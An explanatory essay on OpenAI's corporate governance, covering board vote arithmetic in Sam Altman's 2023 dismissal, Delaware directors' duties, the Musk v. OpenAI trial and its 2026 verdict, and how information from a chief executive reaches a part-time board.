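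OpenAI had probably amended its 2016 bylaws by 2023. The 2016 version limited the board to seven directors, but nine were serving in early 2023. It also made the president the chief executive, but in 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. Other rules may have changed at the same time.

OpenAI's original certificate, from December 2015, also states that the corporation "shall not have any members". If that clause was still in force in 2023, Altman could have argued that it overrode the bylaws and that his removal from the board was therefore invalid. Fried and Reiter treat the directors as members, and no court had to decide the question because Altman was back within days. Even if he had been right, the four directors could have given up the element of surprise, called a special meeting and dismissed him as chief executive by four votes to two.

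### The votes in 2023

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Zilis, venture capitalist Reid Hoffman and former Republican congressman Will Hurd left that year. OpenAI did not replace them before November, so fewer votes were needed to remove a director.

| Directors in office | Votes needed to remove one | Votes needed to block removal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
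| 6 | 4 | 3 |

The four directors who eventually dismissed Altman were a majority of the six-member board, but with nine directors they would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd to join them. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted that six was an unusually small board for such a valuable company, and quoted Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's former chief executive, as saying that boards usually have eight to 15 directors. A board of 15 would have needed eight votes, and eight people would have found it much harder than four to keep a secret for weeks.

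But the smaller board also helped Altman in one way. To block his removal, he needed only one ally besides Brockman on a board of six, compared with three on a board of nine. The removal took the votes of all four other directors, so any one of them could have blocked it by refusing to sign.

A refusal would probably have led to a stalemate. Altman, Brockman and the director who had changed sides would have had three votes, one too few to remove any of the others. The bylaws called for annual elections, but directors stayed in office until the members elected successors, so waiting for terms to end would not have helped either side.

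Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, one director changing sides mattered much less. Four directors remained, so a majority was three. When Sutskever turned against the dismissal on Monday, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three votes. They could have removed Sutskever from the board by signing another members' consent. To get his job back through a vote, Altman needed three of the four people who had just dismissed him. If only two had changed their minds, the board would have been split evenly, unable to rehire him or agree on anyone else.

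The dismissal was therefore formally more secure on Monday than it had been on Thursday. The three remaining directors backed down even though they still had a majority.

### Who chooses the next directors

In a company with stockholders, a dismissed founder with enough shares can replace the directors who dismissed them. Klaassen tried this seven months after his dismissal by signing written consents as Allegro's majority common stockholder. The Court of Chancery upheld his removal of one director and his election of another, but rejected his other changes because the investors had rights over those seats. In several older cases, judges had objected to surprise dismissals and similar manoeuvres because a warning would have given the person targeted a chance to change the board first.

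Altman could not turn to shareholders to replace the board, because the nonprofit had none. Once he and Brockman were out, only the four directors who had dismissed them could elect new ones. If all four had resigned without first electing successors, nobody would have been entitled under the bylaws to elect a new board. Altman therefore had to negotiate with the people he wanted to replace, and much of the weekend's bargaining was about who would take their seats.

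Ordinary corporations have a similar rule for empty board seats. Delaware Code's *§ 223. Vacancies and newly created directorships* (2012) lets the remaining directors fill them by majority vote, even if only one director is left, unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise. In an ordinary corporation, however, stockholders can later vote the new directors out.

A fight for control of a board like OpenAI's can therefore start long before anyone proposes a dismissal. Sutskever at one point thought Toner should give up her seat. If she had resigned in October and nobody had replaced her, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have been a majority of the remaining five. If a supporter of Altman had replaced her, the board would have split three to three, and he would have kept his job. But electing that supporter would have required a majority of the members voting, so with all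 five present, Altman and Brockman would have needed one more vote.

Changing the number of seats can have the same effect. The members set the size of OpenAI's board, so four of the six could have created new seats and filled them with allies. They could not have removed an opponent by cutting seats, because the bylaws did not let a cut end a director's term early. Each appointment to a self-electing board shapes the next one. A chief executive who is a director has a say in every appointment, and so helps choose the people who may later have to judge that executive.

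### When the board sits above a subsidiary

A nonprofit that controls a company does not necessarily employ the company's chief executive. If the company is a corporation with its own board, the nonprofit is legally its stockholder. Under the Westech decision, the nonprofit can choose the company's directors but cannot dismiss its officers unless the certificate gives it that right.

Dismissing the chief executive therefore takes two votes, one by the nonprofit's board and one by the subsidiary's directors. The nonprofit's board first decides by majority that the chief executive should go, then asks the subsidiary's directors to carry out the dismissal. If they refuse, the nonprofit can use its shares to replace them, and the new directors can vote on the dismissal. The nonprofit can replace the directors by written consent, without notice, if it holds a majority of the voting shares and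 the certificate has no special terms. If all the new directors agree, they can sign the dismissal the same day.

The nonprofit only has to replace enough of the subsidiary's directors to win the vote. If three of seven directors already want the chief executive to go, replacing one of the other four is enough for a majority. If a bylaw requires two thirds of the directors to dismiss the chief executive, the nonprofit can keep replacing directors until it has the votes.

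The extra vote still makes a dismissal less certain. Noble objected that Gorman's bylaw could have forced Westech's board to carry out a dismissal that conflicted with the directors' own duties. The nonprofit can choose new directors who seem likely to dismiss the chief executive, but it cannot order them to, because they have those duties too. It also has to find people willing to join a board during a dispute. If the same people sit on both boards, the second vote may be little more than a formality, but a director who opposes the dismissal can then vote against it on both boards.

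In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit did not face this obstacle, because its main subsidiaries were not corporations and it owned the company that managed them. A corporate structure map reviewed by Fortune (2023) showed that the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company in which employees and investors had their stakes. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, describes this as "management-level" control. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has instead had the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors.

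## What the law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

OpenAI's bylaws let its directors dismiss Sam Altman without giving a reason, but they must use that power in line with their fiduciary duties to the organisation. These duties matter for safety because directors who dismiss a chief executive want to know that a court will not hold them liable, while the fear of a lawsuit for doing nothing might move directors who are reluctant to act on a safety concern. Delaware's courts protect boards that act and seldom penalise a board for failing to do so.

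### Care, loyalty and the charity's purpose

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Delaware's courts find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent, which is much worse than making an ordinary mistake. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court ruled that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had breached this duty when they agreed to sell the business at a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the contract. The next year Delaware's legislature let companies shield their directors from paying damages for this kind of breach, and most large companies now do.

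The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the organisation's benefit, not their own. A director would breach it by voting to dismiss a chief executive in order to take the job, or by protecting a chief executive in return for business. A company cannot shield its directors from damages for disloyalty.

The directors of a charity must also keep to its purpose. Lawyers often call this the duty of obedience, although some treat it as part of loyalty. David Schizer, the former law school dean who testified for Elon Musk, told the jury that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. He said a board oversees the officers and does not manage the work itself, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is an especially important part of its job. He also said it is appropriate for directors to discharge a chief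 executive if they determine that person is not advancing the mission, which is weaker than saying they must.

The wording of the purpose determines how tightly the duty binds directors. OpenAI's founders set it up to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", for the public's benefit and not for anyone's private gain, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Two directors who disagreed about releasing a model could both find support in those words. Directors can also change the wording. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's side said that OpenAI amended its certificate in 2022 to remove a commitment to open source.

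### The business judgment rule

When somebody challenges a board's decision, a Delaware judge starts by presuming that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. This presumption is called the business judgment rule. To overcome it, the challenger has to produce facts showing, for example, that most of the directors who decided stood to gain personally, or that they hardly looked into the matter. Otherwise the judge does not consider whether the decision was wise. Judges defend the rule by arguing that they know less about running a company than its directors do, and that directors who had to pay for honest mistakes would avoid every risk.

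The rule can protect directors even when they handle a dismissal badly. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and let him go 14 months later with about $130 million in severance. Stockholders sued, and after a trial the Court of Chancery found that the directors had fallen well short of best practice but were not liable. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2006.

Directors who dismiss a chief executive over safety can therefore win in court without proving that a model was dangerous. They must have looked at the evidence, believed it, and had no personal stake in the result. At an ordinary company they would also have to connect the danger to the stockholders' interests, which is rarely hard.

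The same presumption covers directors who look at that evidence and keep the chief executive. They may think the warnings are overblown, or that the company would fail under anyone else. Delaware treats a deliberate decision not to act as a business judgment. Directors who never consider the matter lose the protection, because they have made no decision for it to cover.

OpenAI's directors would probably have kept the presumption in 2023. They were careless not to interview the people named in Ilya Sutskever's memo, but they had talked for weeks and had documents from a senior executive. An opponent could instead have attacked the directors' motives, because Altman had reduced Sutskever's role and Helen Toner's seat had been in question. If a judge had accepted both arguments, only two of the four directors would have been free of a conflict, and the board might have had to prove that it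 had treated Altman fairly. But courts don't usually count a quarrel as a conflict. They look for a financial stake or for dependence on somebody who has one.

### Whether directors may let the business fail

OpenAI's executives told the directors in November 2023 that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her reply has considerable merit as a statement of law.

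For a charity, a business is only a means to its purpose. A medical charity may close a clinic that harms its patients, even if the clinic brings in most of the charity's money. OpenAI had warned publicly that it might put its purpose ahead of its business. Its investors had accepted that they could lose their whole investment, and its 2018 charter states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that rival.

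Yet directors must also look after what the charity owns. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. By 2023 nearly everything OpenAI's charity had was in the business. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that after OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. If the company had collapsed, the charity would have had very little left to pursue its mission with.

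Judges can be sceptical of a board that gives up a charity's main activity. In 1999 the directors of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell the hospital and spend the proceeds on clinics elsewhere in New York. The state's attorney general objected, and a judge refused to approve the sale because the directors had not shown that it would promote the hospital's purpose.

Toner was right that a charity's directors may let its business collapse if they honestly conclude, on good information, that every alternative would be worse for the mission. That conclusion is hard to justify. By the Monday after Altman's dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to join Microsoft, where they could have continued the same work under a board that owed its duties to Microsoft's stockholders. The directors would have had to explain why this was safer than reinstating Altman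 under closer supervision, and an attorney general might well have asked them to do so.

### The duty of oversight

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but for a long time it was unclear how the law treated directors who made no decision because nobody had told them of a problem. The Court of Chancery addressed this in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle charges that it had paid doctors for referring patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for informing them about the company's compliance with the law. But he thought only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable, and he called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

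Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show either that the directors made no effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it produced. Both are forms of bad faith and therefore breach the duty of loyalty, so the directors lose their usual protection from damages.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim could survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015 its products spread listeria, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report bad results to it, although managers had been receiving such results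 for years. The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough because, on the facts alleged, the board itself had made no effort to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" for a company with a single product. The case later settled for $60 million.

Most claims of this kind still fail at an early stage. A stockholder has to describe the board's bad faith in detail before gaining access to the company's emails or questioning anyone under oath. The main source of evidence at that stage is the company's records, which stockholders have a right to inspect, but since 2025 Delaware has largely limited this right to formal documents such as minutes. If the minutes show that a committee met and heard reports, the claim usually fails, largely regardless of how well the committee did its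 job. And because stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, they have to show that the company lost money. If an AI system badly hurt strangers but cost its maker nothing, stockholders would have no damages to claim.

AI safety would very likely count as a central risk at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, because each makes its money from one kind of product and has said publicly that this product could be catastrophic. The Court of Chancery has applied the reasoning of *Marchand* to aircraft safety at Boeing. It is less clear whether that reasoning covers dangers that no law addresses. The court has been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks. In 2009 it dismissed a claim over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. In 2022 it dismissed one over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the directors had not let the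 company break any law. Blue Bell, the company in *Marchand*, was by contrast subject to food safety rules.

Legislation on AI therefore makes these claims more plausible. In September 2025 California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents. If a chief executive released a model in breach of the company's framework, and the directors knew and did nothing, a stockholder could cite a violation of the law as well as a danger.

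Officers also owe the duty of oversight. In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior executives must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company, so one who knowingly kept a serious safety warning from the directors could be in breach of this duty. That would give the board a legal reason for dismissal as well as a practical one.

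### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholder and public interests, a duty that plainly permits them to dismiss a chief executive for endangering the public. It is very hard to argue that they were required to dismiss one, because Delaware's statute treats the balance as lawful if the decision was informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to members of the public. Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so directors with the usual protection from liability would not have to pay damages for it.

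Stockholders can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company. OpenAI was worth around $852 billion in May 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), so a 2% stake would have been worth about $17 billion. Brockman, whose stake Musk's lawyers put at $30 billion, could have sued on his own, but a worried researcher with a stake below 2% would have needed other stockholders to join the suit.

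The ownership threshold for suing falls steeply once a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, to 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. A pension fund or a rich individual can buy that much quickly. OpenAI was preparing for a listing when Musk's case ended, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. But shareholders could also use this right to sue directors they consider too cautious, and most people who buy shares do so to make money. Delaware's first decision on these duties, in July 2026, concerned the sale of a company, so nobody yet knows how a judge would treat a complaint about safety.

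### Whether any duty compels a dismissal

Directors must find out about serious dangers and respond to them honestly, but the law lets them choose the response. McDonald's directors, for example, learned that the head of human resources had harassed an employee, and they disciplined him instead of firing him. In March 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warning and whether to fire him was a business judgment.

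Some facts could legally require a board to dismiss its chief executive. Suppose the directors know that the chief executive has hidden evidence that a model is dangerous, has broken a promise to stop, and will do it again under any arrangement they can devise. They keep the executive anyway because a dismissal would upset investors. At a charity this would betray the charity's purpose, and at a company it would probably be bad faith. But directors can almost always find a lesser step to try, such as a new reporting line or a written warning, and a court would have trouble calling that dishonest. Even if the directors lost in court, the likely result would be damages awarded years later, and the chief executive would stay in the job in the meantime.

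### Who can take a charity's directors to court

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, so the state attorney general, acting for the public, is mainly responsible for enforcing their duties. Delaware's attorney general supervises OpenAI's nonprofit because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's does because OpenAI has its headquarters and most of its activities there. They can investigate, sue, and use the threat of a lawsuit to negotiate, as both did before deciding in 2025 not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Both are elected and have many other charities to supervise.

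Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court let some of the college's trustees sue the majority, who wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. The court saw practical difficulties in relying on the attorney general alone. It worried about harassing lawsuits from the general public, but saw less risk from trustees, who are few and are responsible for running the charity.

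A California statute now lets a charity's directors and officers sue over a breach of its charitable trust, so outvoted directors can sue their colleagues. Anyone with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets can also sue, as can anyone the attorney general authorises. Toner and Tasha McCauley could have tried this in November 2023, but only before they gave up their seats in the deal that brought Altman back, because a director must start the case while in office.

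Employees, customers and the public are not among those who can enforce these duties. They can complain to an attorney general and sometimes file a brief in someone else's case. In Musk's lawsuit, the judge accepted one from Encode Justice, an AI policy group, and another from Delaware's attorney general, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*.

Donors' right to sue was less certain. To stop Musk's case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the claim, and that his gifts had never created a charitable trust. The dispute was largely about which of two editions of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, should apply. The 2012 edition expressly allows the person who creates a charitable trust to sue to enforce it, which the 1959 edition barred. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez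 Rogers held in January 2026 that California's courts follow the newer edition. She relied partly on a case in which a donor had endowed a chair in heart surgery research at the University of California, Los Angeles, and sued when the university did not appoint a qualified person to it.

Her ruling helps only donors who attached a specific purpose to their gift, because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to let a jury decide whether he had attached those conditions. She also rejected the argument that he had lost his rights by giving through intermediaries, because accepting it would make many charitable trusts considerably harder to enforce.

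### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, and by the verdict, two claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He alleged that they had breached a charitable trust by moving OpenAI's work into a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. The judge had refused his early request to stop the restructuring and thought it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed at all, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI (2026) reminded her of that refusal shortly before the trial, when the two sides were arguing over what Musk could ask for.

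According to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay about $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. The judge, not the jury, would have decided both requests. If she had granted the removals, a former donor and competitor would have used a court to oust Altman, whom OpenAI's board had removed only briefly. But she did not let Musk present himself as suing simply for the charity's benefit. When his lawyers said he would give the money to the nonprofit, she told them to proceed on the basis that he was claiming it for himself or drop the case, according to KTVU.

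The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Schizer, who had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees, told the jury that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission and that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. He also thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 restructuring without properly working out what it was getting in return. His opinions assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. When a lawyer objected during cross-examination that he knew nothing about AI technology, he answered that he did not need to in order to describe a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

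OpenAI called two law professors. Daniel Hemel of New York University testified that for-profit affiliates are "pretty much the norm" at large nonprofits, citing Mozilla and Hershey among his examples. John Coates of Harvard said the nonprofit had benefited from its business, turning $60 million into a stake worth $200 billion. Their testimony is a good answer to the charge that Altman had looted a charity, but it doesn't address how a board should treat a chief executive it cannot believe. By then both sides were measuring the mission largely in dollars. When a defence lawyer asked Schizer whether OpenAI lacked the money for any part of its mission, he replied that it could have had more if the board had done its job.

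The judge kept much of the material on safety and supervision out of the trial. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling jurors what the two attorneys general had decided, because nobody from their offices would be there to answer questions. She also barred them from describing WilmerHale's inquiry into Altman's dismissal as an independent investigation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, could testify that AI is powerful and risky and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway, but not that the results could be catastrophic. During the trial, she refused to let lawyers answer jurors' questions about AI safety, saying that there might one day be a trial about AI damaging humanity but that this was a different case.

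On May 18 the nine jurors found unanimously for OpenAI in less than two hours. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021, as OpenAI had argued, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The time limit for the unjust enrichment claim was shorter.

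The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and Musk had written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk argued that he could not have sued over something that had not yet happened. He testified that suspecting someone of planning to steal a car is different from losing the car, according to KTVU, and he said the theft of the charity happened with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

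Any donor would face his difficulty when a charity changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of trouble may do so before any breach has occurred, but waiting until the breach is obvious may mean missing the deadline to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, which is another reason that office matters more than any donor.

Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge suggested that the appeal might be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). When Musk knew enough to sue is mostly a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The jury's advisory role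 could complicate the appeal, because an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeal judges would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers' own decision.

The jury and the judge did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached one, whether Altman had misled the board, or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him and wrong to let him return. The request to remove Altman failed along with the claims it depended on, so it remains unknown whether an American court would order a charity to remove its chief executive at a donor's request. One trial judge ruled that a donor may sue at all, and other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

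## What directors can find out

Delaware's courts protect directors who inform themselves before they act, but a part-time board gets most of its information from the chief executive it supervises. If the directors begin to doubt the chief executive's honesty, they need other sources. OpenAI's directors had few such sources in 2023, and one senior executive supplied most of the written evidence they used.

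### How information reaches a board

Outside directors usually meet a few times a year. The chief executive and the board's chair normally set the agenda, and the company's staff write the board papers. Greg Brockman chaired OpenAI's board in 2023 and was also the company's president, so he and the chief executive probably had the most say over what the outside directors discussed.

Delaware law lets every director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. But a director has to know that a document exists before asking for it. An employee who volunteers a document takes a risk, because the chief executive has power over their pay and prospects.

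OpenAI's outside directors were not in the office enough to learn much informally. Ilya Sutskever recalled in his deposition that he saw Tasha McCauley there about as often as the board met. Helen Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and neither attended every meeting in person. Sutskever was a fellow director and knew the research better than almost anyone, but he did not often talk to either of them in 2023 before he raised his complaints about Altman.

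Directors also need someone to tell them what a technical result means. An ice cream maker's board can ask whether a listeria test was positive, but Toner testified that there is no clear-cut way to test AI models for safety and that making them is "more like alchemy than chemistry" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Without clear-cut tests, a director depends heavily on whoever interprets the results, usually someone who works for the chief executive.

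### Why an executive might tell an independent board less

A chief executive can have reasons to keep directors uninformed even with no misconduct to hide. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and supervises the chief executive. An executive who tells the directors more gets better advice, but also makes them more likely to interfere.

In the model, a company must choose one project. The executive learns which group of projects is worth investigating and decides whether to tell the board. If the directors know the group, they can work out which project in it is best for stockholders; otherwise they can only guess. They then decide how much effort to put into supervision. More effort makes them more likely to take control of the decision. If they don't take control, the executive chooses after hearing their advice. The executive prefers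 a slightly different project from the one that is best for stockholders and values being in control for its own sake.

An informed board tries harder to take control because it can do more good with it. A board's independence in the model is a number, I, between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that the directors find it less costly to go against the executive. In the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005) show that the executive shares the information only if I is no higher than

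(V − v) / (v × (b − v)).

Here V is the executive's uncertainty, without the board's advice, about which project is best, and v is the uncertainty that remains after good advice. Both are measured as variances. The value the executive puts on control is b. The top of the fraction is the benefit of advice. The limit falls as the executive values control more. If b is no larger than v, the executive always shares.

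As an invented example, suppose better advice is worth 2 to the executive and staying in control is worth 100. If talking to a friendly board raises the chance of losing control by one percentage point, the expected loss is 1, so talking is worth it. If talking to a more independent board raises that chance by five points, the expected loss is 5, and the executive keeps quiet.

Stockholders may therefore do better with a board that supervises less. Adams and Ferreira also find that if the executive is likely enough to be the only one with the information, stockholders will always choose a board friendly enough to hear it. An AI company's outside directors know far less than its executives, so the model seems to imply that such a company should have a friendly board. But the stockholders in the model care only about the company's value. A nonprofit board that exists partly to stop a reckless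 executive gains little from hearing more if it has become too friendly to act. It would do better to find sources of information that the executive doesn't control. Adams and Ferreira's other remedy is to have one board advise and another supervise, as companies in some European countries do, because the executive can then get advice without informing the supervisors.

One limit of the model is that its executive can stay silent but cannot lie, whereas OpenAI's directors complained of both silence and lying. Another is that supervision means overruling a project, not dismissing anyone, although Adams and Ferreira quote a business writer who considered a formal vote to overrule a chief executive "tantamount to firing". They also assume that the board cannot simply punish silence, because busy directors may not know what they should have been told.

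Evidence for the model is hard to collect. Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to measure how much managers tell their boards. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, who surveyed research on boards, point to the broader problem that a board's make-up and actions influence each other. If companies in trouble tend to appoint independent directors, for instance, independence will look harmful even if it helps.

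OpenAI fits the model only partly. By Sutskever's account, most of its directors were on good terms with Altman when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the model would predict that Altman told them about it. He may not have expected useful advice from them. When advice is worth nothing, V equals v, the limit falls to zero, and the chief executive tells even a very friendly board nothing.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

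Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors supervise the company, as Robertson and colleagues reported. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Three of the directors ran the company, so "entire" cannot be literally true, but her statement supports Toner's account. Zilis had no vote of her own to defend, because she had left the board before the dismissal, and she sent Altman a message of support afterwards.

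Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman forthcoming. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. The research-project defence is reasonable for launch day, when hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to matter so much. It is a weaker excuse for anything Altman left out later, because directors had complained by then.

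OpenAI launched its startup fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and Altman legally owned it. Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the board this, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. The company replied that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. OpenAI transferred control of it in 2024. The directors needed to know about his ownership even if he stood to make nothing, because OpenAI's rules on who could vote depended on who had a financial stake.

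McCauley also testified that directors worried about conflicts of interest that Altman had not disclosed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Musk's lawyers brought up OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman holds stakes: the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Zilis said a possible deal with Helion "felt super out of left field" because the company had no official product yet. She also had reason to question the deal because she knew that Altman and Brockman had invested in Helion.

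The complaints about safety processes matter most for a safety-based removal. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Keach Hagey gave two examples in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. In late 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors heard about it from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

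If Hagey's account is right, the first example is stronger evidence than the second, because Toner could compare what Altman had said with a document. In the second case, Altman may not have known about the breach, or may have thought it was up to Microsoft to explain it. Either way, the directors learned by chance that a safety review had been skipped.

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer asked Altman on the witness stand whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered, "I believe so." When the lawyer said that people Altman had done business with called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that."

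McCauley said of the board, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." OpenAI's structure, she said, depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. She also said the directors were hearing that others at the company had begun "copying" the dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice reported. If so, asking Altman's subordinates might not have helped.

### How Sutskever compiled his dossier

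The directors' main written evidence was Sutskever's 52-page memo. Most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati. Sutskever testified that the outside directors had heard his complaints in person, and that Adam D'Angelo had then most likely asked for the screenshots. They included Murati's written review of Altman and, Sutskever thought, text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever probably showed Murati the finished memo, and said he had "fully believed" what she told him.

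Much of the text also came from Murati. She was the source for a claim that Altman had set her and Daniela Amodei, then an OpenAI executive, against each other, and for a claim that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Sutskever did not ask Brockman about the Stripe claim. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of subtly retaliating against Murati for her criticism. He named a colleague who had been at their meetings, but did not speak to that colleague either.

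Some of the memo described Altman as indecisive, which is a fair criticism of a manager but little evidence of dishonesty. According to one passage, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had not taken a firm position. Sutskever told the lawyers that he thought these conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

In the memo, Sutskever suggested several people the directors could talk to, including the senior researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up. By 2025 he considered second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", and the directors could have treated his memo that way.

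Testimony in 2026 filled some of the gaps. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he sometimes deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). This matched Sutskever's complaint about what Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki. Murati now runs a rival startup, and she had a grievance against Altman because she thought he had undermined her. But she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, which makes it less likely that she invented complaints to get rid of him.

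### What a second report is worth

A calculation shows why it mattered that so much of the dossier came from one person. Suppose directors think there is a one in ten chance that their chief executive has seriously misled them, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a report that is four times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. This multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. A second report of the same strength, if it is independent of the first, raises the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%.

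| What the directors have heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| The same report, repeated by someone who heard it from the first source | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
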